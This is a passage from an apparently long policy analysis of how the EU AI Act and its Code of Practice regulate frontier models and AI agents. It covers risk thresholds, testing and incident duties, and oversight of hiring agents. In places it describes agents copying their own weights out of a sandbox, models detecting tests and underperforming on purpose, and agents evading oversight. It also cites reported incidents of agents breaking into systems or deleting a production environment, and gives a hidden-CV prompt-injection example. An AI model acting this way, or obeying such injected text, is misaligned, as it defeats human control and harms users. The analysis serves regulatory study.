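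Reach is a simpler ground for classifying a popular model as posing systemic risk, because the criteria refer to capabilities or impact. This argument works best for a service whose provider knows its customers. People can download open weights and run them on a private server without registering with the developer, so even a widely used model may have few registered business users. The study *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure reach and considers harms, such as bias, that become systemic through wide use.

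The scientific panel can start the designation process with a qualified alert, or the Commission can act on its own initiative. An alert also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model directly, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), and the Office can appoint experts from the panel to do the testing. The results could provide the evidence for a designation, especially when a foreign developer has published little about its model.

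As of early December 2026, no designation appears to be public. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, so any designation should eventually appear there. In February, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that the Commission had put off rules on the detailed criteria for designation, according to an internal document. The Commission can still designate a model under the existing Annex XIII, but without more precise criteria a provider has more room to contest the decision.

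Designation also comes late. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, sometimes before training, and must disprove the risk. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission has to notice it, gather evidence and make its case, and the extra duties start only when the provider learns of the decision. By then, people may have been using the model for months, and an open-weight model will have spread to computers that no provider controls. The provider can ask for a reassessment from six months after designation if it has new reasons.

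How the Act treats V4-Pro in practice depends on a few per cent of computation. If the model's total exceeded 10^25 FLOP and DeepSeek failed to notify the Commission, the duties would date from the moment it crossed the threshold, and the Commission could fine the company for the missing notification. If the total stayed just below, DeepSeek would in practice have no systemic-risk duties for the model until the Commission designated it. On the Commission's reading of the Act, however, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class from the moment it has them, even below the threshold. Only the compute thresholds currently trigger a duty to notify, so the provider of such a model would have to recognise its status but would not have to tell anyone.

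### Changing the threshold

The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law. The threshold would have to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to keep catching models of a fixed ability, but rise as developers spend more on training if the aim is to single out the leading models.

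Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and recommended in 2025 that the Commission raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can examine only a limited number thoroughly. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the number twice a year. Alternatively, they suggest setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, which would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP with Grok 4 as the reference.

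The concern about numbers is well founded. The drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above even 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The first model above that level was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

The Commission had not adopted the recommendation by the time the Omnibus took effect in July 2026. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the AI Office's workload, but it would affect foreign developers unevenly. On the estimates above, Grok 4 and probably Claude Opus 4 would remain above the threshold, while every Chinese model in the table would drop below it. To apply the safety duties to any of those Chinese models, the Commission would have to show that the model had high-impact capabilities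 or designate it.

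## What must the makers of these models do about autonomous behaviour?

Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, which The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes as protection against theft and misuse.

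The article leaves the methods open. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law lists broad risks but does not specify which tests would provide useful evidence about them. The voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns the four duties into ten commitments with numbered measures.

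Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco has signed the Code and is training a model that will run coding agents for European customers. The training will use more than 10^25 FLOP, so the laboratory has notified the Commission.

### The framework and the named risks

The laboratory first needs a safety and security framework, a document that explains how it manages systemic risk across its models. Under Measure 1.1, it must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The framework must define tiers of risk for the model and the safeguards each tier requires. It must also include an estimate of when the laboratory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The laboratory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days (Measure 1.4) and review the framework at least once a year after release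 (Measure 1.3).

Commitment 8 requires the laboratory to decide who is responsible for these risks. One accepted arrangement under Measure 8.1 is to have them monitored by an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for this measure, which it identifies as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

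Next, the laboratory must identify the risks. Measure 2.1 requires a broad search, but four risks in Appendix 1.4 are compulsory for every model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks that the model makes easier or more damaging
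- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Measure 2.2 then requires scenarios for each risk. For a coding model, a loss-of-control scenario might be an agent copying the model's weights to an outside server, and a cyber scenario might be a criminal group using the agent to break into hospital computer systems.

The chapter covers models but not the systems that companies build from them, which could be a serious weakness in how it deals with agents. Its preamble is meant to limit this problem by extending the risk assessment to software that others may foreseeably build the model into. Appendix 1.3 lists sources of risk that a provider must consider. Some are abilities, such as operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using a computer and evading human oversight. Others are tendencies, including "lawlessness", which means acting without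 reasonable regard to the legal duties a person would have in the same position. The list also includes access to tools, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems.

### Testing a model that can use tools

The laboratory runs lighter tests during development, at points it chooses in advance, such as after a given amount of training. It must complete a full assessment before release (Measure 1.2). Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

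Appendix 3.2 is the most important part for agents. It requires the laboratory to test the model as it expects people to use it, with equivalent tools and supporting software. If customers will give the coding agent a browser and a command line, testing the model alone in a chat window will not be enough. The testers must also draw out the model's abilities as fully as a relevant attacker could, and reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

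The testers need adequate time and access, including access to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model (Appendix 3.5), unless the provider cannot find anyone qualified despite searching early, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In the first case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. In the second, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. A reference model must normally have passed a full assessment, but under Appendix 2.1, models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 also qualify if the provider knows them well and has no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. A provider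 could therefore skip outside testing for a new model by comparing it with an older one that never went through the Code's process.

### The decision to release

The laboratory estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. Under Measure 3.4, it can give the estimate as a number or as a verbal rating such as "moderate". Measure 4.1 requires the laboratory to compare the results with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin, and Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. This rule covers development and use as well as release, which matters because an agent could escape during testing.

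If the risks are too high, the provider must add safeguards and assess the model again. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that withstand deliberate attack but lets the provider choose which ones to use. Its examples include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, to vetted partners, which a legal analysis published by Mondaq interprets as staged access.

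For agents, Measure 5.1 suggests but does not require specialised communication protocols, tools for monitoring incidents and ways to identify models. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that providers still lack guidance on what counts as adequate protection against loss of control for agents. They also find it unclear whether a model's provider is responsible for harm that arises only when several agents interact, with no single output being harmful.

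Commitment 6, on security, requires the laboratory to plan for outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for insiders, including AI models. Appendix 4.4 therefore includes sandboxes, which isolate a model from other computers so that it cannot copy its own weights elsewhere. However, a model is exempt from the whole commitment if a more capable model has downloadable weights. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead, but less sense for an agent that breaks out of its sandbox, because the availability of a better model does not reduce the damage the agent can do outside.

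The laboratory sets all this out in a model report, which it must normally give the AI Office by the day of release (Measure 7.7). The Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the laboratory is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold (Measure 7.2). It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3), so that officials can see what an agent did as well as its score.

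If the laboratory adds a tool that materially changes what the model can do, it must complete a new assessment before offering the change to customers (Measure 7.6). If a customer connects the model to the same tool, the laboratory only has to update its report on the model within a reasonable time after learning of a material change in how the model is used. The laboratory must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions that include a model whose abilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report.

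### After release

Measure 3.5 requires the laboratory to keep gathering information about the model's abilities and behaviour once people are using it. If the laboratory sells its own coding agent, it must monitor the model inside that product. For agents that customers build, it has more choice in how to do this. The examples include user feedback, incident forms, rewards for reporting flaws and privacy-preserving analysis of logs.

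The laboratory must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model produces a chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, the evaluators must be able to see it. The laboratory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

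Measure 9.3 sets the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of model weights by a thief or by the model itself | 5 days |
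| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the provider becomes aware that its model was directly or indirectly involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. If the San Francisco laboratory learns on a Monday that a customer's agent has seriously breached a company's network, it has until Saturday to report. The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the laboratory's response. The laboratory must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that.

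A laboratory might not hear for months about an incident involving an agent that someone else operates. Measure 9.1 therefore requires it to check sources such as police and media reports and to tell customers how to report incidents. Near misses have no separate reporting deadline, but the laboratory must include relevant patterns of them in its incident reports.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about which events providers must report. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, Hennis questioned whether the law required a report (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). Herbosch considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them of their incidents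 before making them public (Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*).

### Who signed, and what the others must show

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms. The safety chapter is relevant only to signatories that have a model with systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported a longer initial list of some 26 signatories. Companies may withdraw at any time, and the Commission notes that some names appear on the list late.

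xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign and had still not done so when enforcement began, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list either.

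A company that refuses to sign the Code still has the same duties, because they come from Article 55 and the Code adds none of its own. It must tell the AI Office what measures it takes and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's. The company can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code.

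During the first year, the European Commission treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. It ended this leniency when enforcement began.

### How much the chapter binds

The weakest point is that providers set their own risk thresholds. Measure 4.1 requires tiers that are measurable and based on what a model can do, but it gives no figures. Two laboratories could both meet the formal requirements even if one set its highest cyber tier at an agent that breaks into a small company's network without help and the other at an agent that shuts down a national power grid.

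At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider therefore has to plan for a more dangerous model, but it can still add a higher tier when a model reaches the old one, provided it justifies the new threshold and records the change in a log that the AI Office sees.

Defenders of the Code can answer that the AI Office may reject a threshold that is too lax. Their argument has support in the text, under which following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs acknowledge difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but call the result "the best framework of its kind in the world". A universal figure would also be hard to set for risks that nobody can yet measure well, and it could soon be out of date.

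To reject a threshold, however, the Office would have to show that it was not "appropriate". The chapter defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but this definition sets no limit on acceptable risk. As of early December 2026, no such rejection appears to be public. The Office's first formal requests on safety covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Until the Office contests a threshold, the chapter's firmest requirements are the procedural ones on reports, outside testing and deadlines.

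### What the evidence on compliance shows

No study appears to have scored companies' frameworks against the final Code. The closest attempt, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, matched more than a dozen companies' public documents to a draft of the Code, measure by measure, but did not judge whether the companies complied. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI has published its own account of how its practices align with the Code.

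*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be expected since those industries have had decades of practice. The commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. Many of these frameworks have since changed, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the newer ones still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

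Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models directly, using 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks sorted under the Code's four named risks. They reworded the requests and placed them in simulated workplaces where the model acted as an agent under pressure to finish a task. Scores in the table are out of 100, and a higher score means a safer result. The last column comes from the Commission's list.

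| Developer | Overall | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Signed the Code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 73.5 | 75.4 | 73.3 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 67.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 | Yes |
| xAI | 59.6 | 60.2 | 71.2 | Safety chapter only |
| Z.ai | 59.3 | 65.0 | 61.1 | No |
| Google | 50.9 | 52.9 | 52.3 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 48.3 | 52.9 | 47.8 | No |
| Meta | 33.9 | 32.5 | 34.3 | No |
| DeepSeek | 31.6 | 38.8 | 23.5 | No |
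| Mistral | 17.9 | 25.2 | 10.2 | Yes |

Whether a company signed is a poor guide to its score. Mistral came last despite signing everything, and Z.ai beat Google on all three measures shown without signing anything. The scores also depend on the method, falling by 14 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues counted only each model's worst response to an item. They warn that their index does not measure legal compliance, and a company with a low score may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that its less capable models pose little risk.

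The Future of Life Institute's index, which covers governance as well as technical risk, also gave Mistral an F. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that xAI received an F too, although it came third in the behavioural tests. A different chapter of the Code covers transparency. On that measure, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gave signatories' models an average of 27.6, barely above the 26.3 for non-signatories' models.

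All the behavioural evidence, including the evaluations that Article 55 requires, depends on a model acting in tests much as it would elsewhere. But models can sometimes recognise an evaluation, an ability that Appendix 1.3 lists among the sources of systemic risk. A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as usual, but its good behaviour in that test is weak evidence of how it will act for a customer.

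The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and Appendix 3.2 requires providers to minimise that risk. An agent that breaks into a test network has still shown that it can do so, whether or not it detected the test, but one that fails may have underperformed deliberately. Loss of control is harder to test because it depends largely on how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring. The monitoring and incident reports required after release may provide better evidence of that risk than any test, but only once people are already using the model.

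## How does the law treat an agent as a product?

The duties in Article 55 apply to a model. A company that gives that model a mailbox, a web browser and a goal and sells the result is also selling an AI system, to which a second set of rules applies. These rules do not mention agents, but the European Commission's view is that they cover agents because an agent is an AI system.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents meet every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", so it covers an agent that asks permission for each step as well as one that never asks.

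Nannini and colleagues think lawmakers deliberately left out a category for agents so that the definition would survive changes in technology. The omission also has a practical reason. Most agents share one basic design, a language model that calls outside tools, but the harm they can do depends on where they work, what actions they take and whose rights those actions affect. The table lists some of the types of agent that Nannini and colleagues distinguish.

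| Agent | Typical actions | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | Drafts email, books travel, manages a calendar | Disclosure rules |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Disclosure rules |
| Customer service | Answers queries, issues refunds | Disclosure rules; high-risk if it feeds into credit decisions about people |
| IT operations | Restarts services, installs patches | High-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
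| Clinical | Summarises records, suggests diagnoses | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification |
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | High-risk |

### Bans and disclosure

The European Commission considers two of the bans in Article 5 particularly relevant to agents. A system may not use manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and it may not exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans cover a practice only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They have applied since February 2025, whatever the agent's purpose.

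The ban on exploiting people's weaknesses covers effects as well as aims. A sales agent that learned to frighten elderly customers into emptying their savings could fall under it even if nobody designed the agent to do so. For this reason, the Commission expects that builders may need safeguards from the design stage. The harm must be significant, however, so an agent that steers a traveller towards a hotel that pays commission would probably not break the ban.

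Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Two weeks before Article 50 began to apply, the European Commission explained how it interprets this duty in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). An agent must disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*.

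The notice must be plain and must come at the first contact. AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives "I am a digital assistant" as an example of wording that is too vague. A line in the terms of use is not enough either. An agent must also answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is a machine. Providers can omit the notice where it is obvious to users that they are dealing with a machine, as it is to programmers who use a coding assistant.

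Systems that communicate only with other machines fall outside this duty, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Article 50 also requires a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, video and sound, but not on source code. Providers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the mark. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

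### One agent, from holidays to hiring

Suppose a company in Seattle builds a personal agent on a language model rented from a laboratory in San Francisco, and sells subscriptions to the agent across the EU. A teacher in Lisbon uses it to book a holiday. The agent compares flights, pays for one and emails a small hotel in Crete to ask for a late check-in.

The Seattle company is the provider of the agent, and the laboratory is the provider of the model. The teacher has no duties, because private users are not deployers under the Act. Annex III does not list travel booking or email, so those tasks do not make the agent high-risk, and Articles 14 and 26, on human oversight and deployers' duties, do not apply. The agent must tell the hotel's owner that it is an AI acting for the teacher, but it does not have to tell the airline's booking system.

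A hotel group in Porto then subscribes and connects the agent to its recruitment mailbox. If the agent only proposes interview times, it performs a "narrow procedural task", which Article 6(3) exempts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives as examples scheduling interviews, acknowledging applications and sorting CVs into a searchable database. The agent is high-risk if it scores or ranks the applicants, or if it searches the web for candidates and draws up a shortlist.

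The hotel group cannot avoid this by having a manager approve the ranking, because in the Commission's view human involvement does not change what a system is for. An exemption under Article 6(3) is also unlikely. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) explains that the provision never covers a system that profiles people. An agent that ranks applicants profiles them, since profiling means using automated processing to evaluate personal characteristics such as performance at work.

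The Seattle company's description of its product determines who is the provider of this hiring system. If the company sold the agent as a travel and email assistant and clearly excluded hiring, the hotel group has changed the agent's purpose and becomes its provider under Article 25, as well as its deployer. If the company advertised the agent for any office task, hiring would count as one of its purposes under the draft guidelines, and the agent would be high-risk from the outset, with the Seattle company as its provider.

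| What the agent does | High-risk? | Provider | Deployer | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books the teacher's holiday | No, if its maker has clearly excluded high-risk uses | Seattle company | None | Disclosure, since August 2026 |
| Schedules interviews | No, if it does nothing else in recruitment | Seattle company | Hotel group | Disclosure, since August 2026 |
| Ranks applicants, although its maker excluded hiring | Yes | Hotel group | Hotel group | Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 |
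| Ranks applicants, after its maker advertised it for any task | Yes | Seattle company | Hotel group | Articles 14 and 26, from December 2027 |

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, avoid trusting it out of habit, override or reverse its output, and stop it.

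Article 26 requires the hotel group, as deployer, to appoint a competent overseer, inform applicants, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant. The group must also stop using the agent if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, and report serious incidents. It would not have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights, because that duty does not cover private employment systems. Gardhouse and Oueslati criticise this gap.

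All of these high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027. Until then, the hotel group can use the agent to rank applicants without complying with these duties, although the EU's data protection law already restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing.

The duties may start later for this agent because of the exemption for systems already on the market. The preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model, if one unit was lawfully on the market in time. An agent may not keep the exemption for long, because builders often replace the underlying model or add tools, and a large enough change would end it.

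### An agent that can do almost anything

A general agent does whatever its user asks, so its purpose is harder to identify than that of a dedicated hiring program. The European Commission proposes to determine it from how the maker presents the agent. Under the draft guidelines, if the contracts, instructions and advertising describe a system as broadly useful and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A company cannot rely on an exclusion in its terms of service if its advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

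DLA Piper reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers promote theirs for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. According to Nannini and colleagues, a company that sells a general platform can either rule out sensitive uses, both by contract and by technical means, or build the platform to meet the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger.

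Under the Commission's reading, a company cannot sell an agent for every use while disclaiming the uses that carry legal duties, but the legal basis for this reading is open to challenge. The Act defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider" and treats foreseeable misuse separately, so a provider could argue that it does not intend a use merely by failing to forbid it. In the draft guidelines, the Commission itself accepts that software for evaluating tenders is not high-risk just because it could theoretically perform a high-risk task. The guidelines will not bind the courts in any case. Consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

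Neither the marketing nor the contract settles what happens when the agent chooses the task. If the hotel group tells it to "sort out the reception vacancy", the agent may decide to rank the applicants, which neither the seller nor the buyer specified. Nannini and colleagues advise builders to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. That is feasible for an agent with a dozen fixed tools. But an agent with an open browser and a command line can take a practically endless range of actions, so the builder would have to restrict its tools before an inventory would be much use.

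### Actions faster than people can review

Suppose 2,000 people apply to the hotel group for summer jobs. The agent could rank them and send the rejections within minutes, but a manager who spent two minutes on each application would need about 67 hours. In practice the manager will check a sample or trust the ranking, and Article 14 warns against uncritical trust.

Stopping the agent may not help either. Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent that has placed orders or made payments may have no safe state to return to. They cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment and caused a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. They also argue that the Act relies mainly on human attention for oversight, whereas control over a fast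 agent depends on automated logging and anomaly-detection software.

The article is more flexible than this criticism suggests, because it requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and lets providers build the safeguards into the software. The Seattle company could let its agent rank applicants freely but hold every rejection until a manager approves it. It could also limit the agent's permissions. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on cybersecurity gives the example of an email agent that needs the right to read messages but not to send or delete them. Nannini and colleagues also suggest varying human review by action, depending on signals such as the model's confidence. All of these measures reduce the speed or independence that customers buy an agent for.

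Such measures may not work for some agents. Nannini and colleagues warn that training by reinforcement learning could lead an agent to evade oversight, and that an agent's behaviour can drift after release as it adapts. If a change goes beyond what the provider planned for and affects compliance, the Act treats it as a substantial modification, and the system needs a new conformity assessment. A provider that cannot trace the drift cannot tell when this has happened. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, nobody could lawfully place such an agent on the market for use in hiring once the high-risk rules apply, unless the exemption for older systems covers it.

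### Duties spread over several companies

Suppose an applicant uses white text to hide an instruction in a CV for any AI that reads it to forward the other applications to an outside address, and the hotel group's agent follows the instruction. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a real case in which hidden instructions on a web page led an agent to steal its user's login details.

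If the agent counts as high-risk and the Seattle company is its provider, four parties had some responsibility for preventing the leak:

- The laboratory must assess and reduce the risk of misuse if its model poses systemic risk.
- The Seattle company must make the agent resistant to attack.
- The firm that supplies the email tool must agree in writing with the Seattle company on the information and technical access it will provide, unless it offers the tool to the public under a free and open-source licence.
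- The hotel group must follow the instructions for use and monitor the agent.

Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the attacks listed in the Act, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, do not fit agents well. But the list includes inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, and a court could read that phrase to cover hidden instructions.

The more serious limitation is that if the agent were not high-risk, only the laboratory's duty would apply. If the same hidden text reached the teacher's agent in a reply from the hotel in Crete, the AI Act would not have required the Seattle company to guard against it, though EU cybersecurity laws might have.

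If the hotel group has become the provider by using the agent for a purpose that its maker excluded, the group must make the agent resistant to attack, even though it cannot retrain the model or change how the software reads attachments. Because of the same exclusion, the Seattle company has no duty to help. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify when responsibility shifts in this way.

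### Agents that work with other agents

Builders often divide a task among several agents. One might collect CVs, another extract the applicants' skills, a third compare them with the job description and a fourth write the emails. Some of these agents could qualify for an exemption on their own. Under the draft guidelines, however, authorities would treat them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The European Commission expressly extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions.

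This works when one company has combined the agents for a purpose, but it is less useful when the agents belong to different people. Suppose an applicant has her own agent rewrite her CV for each vacancy and answer the hotel group's questions. The draft guidelines don't treat tools that candidates use for themselves, such as CV assistants, as high-risk. Her agent and the hotel group's agent might exchange dozens of messages, adapt to each other and reach a result that neither builder tested. Each agent has a provider, but no provider is responsible for the exchange as a whole.

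Disclosure helps only partly. According to Mishcon de Reya, an agent that can interact with people must identify itself and the person it acts for, even when several agents are involved. Messages that pass only between machines are exempt, so the recruiter might never learn that software wrote the applicant's answers unless those answers also reached a person directly.

### Whether technical standards can fill the gaps

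A defender of the Act can reply that none of this calls for a new law. EU product-safety laws set general requirements, and standards bodies work out the detailed methods. Once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. On this view, "effective oversight" is vague for agents only until a standard explains what it involves.

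The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. More than 1,000 experts contribute to their joint committee on AI. Nannini and colleagues describe seven main standards and their progress in early 2026.

| Standard | What it covers for agents | Stage in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | The provider's overall compliance process, including monitoring after sale | Public enquiry completed in January |
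| Risk management | How much the agent does without human involvement | Working draft |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Oversight of systems that act in many steps | Working draft |
| Accuracy and robustness | Performance tests and resilience to attack | Working draft |
| Cybersecurity | Limits on an agent's permissions and access | Working draft |
| Data quality | Management of training and test data | Working draft |
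| Bias | Tests for bias and ways to reduce it | Working draft |

The risk-management draft alone had received more than 400 requests for reconsideration. To save time, the standards bodies decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. They aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. The standards were still unfinished when Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote in May.

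Gardhouse and Oueslati also want standards, but ones that address agents explicitly. They ask how people should oversee an autonomous agent, and how a provider should manage personal data that an agent collects continuously and carries from one context to another. They also ask what accuracy means for open-ended work with no single correct answer, such as allocating housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The Future Society, where they work, was more pessimistic in a report cited by Nannini and colleagues, concluding that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

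Good standards could settle many of these questions, such as which permissions an email agent should have, what it must log and which actions need a person's approval. They could not make every action reversible. They would also apply only to high-risk systems, so they would impose nothing on the teacher's agent. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within its eight existing areas. A general safety duty for personal agents would therefore need new legislation.

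### Brussels or a national authority

The authority that supervises an agent depends largely on who made the agent's underlying model. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office became solely responsible for supervising agents whose developer also made the underlying model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The Seattle company rents its model from an unrelated laboratory, so national authorities supervise its agent, and the Portuguese authorities supervise the hotel group's use of it.

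National authorities remain responsible for some AI systems even where one company makes both the model and the agent. These include systems for law enforcement and border management, some systems used by financial institutions, and certain high-risk systems in Annex III, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

Two authorities could supervise the same software. If the hotel group used the laboratory's own agent for hiring and became its provider under Article 25, the hiring system and its underlying model would have different providers. Portugal would then presumably supervise the hiring system, while the AI Office would continue to supervise the agent that the laboratory sells to consumers. It is less clear who would supervise an agent that sends some tasks to its builder's own model and others to a rented one, and the Omnibus's preamble does not discuss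 that case.

The AI Office is looking for outside experts to help with its share of the work. According to the European Commission, a recent call for tenders includes a contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents. But independent builders and most employers will deal with national authorities, which also enforce most of Article 50.

It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have an authority ready for this work. The Act required all of them to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but delays at national level were one reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. A designated authority also needs staff, technical knowledge and powers under national law before it can investigate anyone. Slovenia's AKOS was already publishing practical advice on disclosure in 2026. In a country whose authority has been designated but is not yet functioning, an agent must still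 identify itself as AI, but a person it deceives may have no working regulator at home to complain to.

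## What can the AI Office do to a developer outside Europe?

The Commission can demand information from a general-purpose model's provider, test the model, request changes or withdrawal, and impose fines. It can do so even if some of the 27 member states have no working regulator. The table lists these powers in the order the Commission would normally use them.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | The company's main rights | Maximum penalty for refusal |
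|---|---|---|---|
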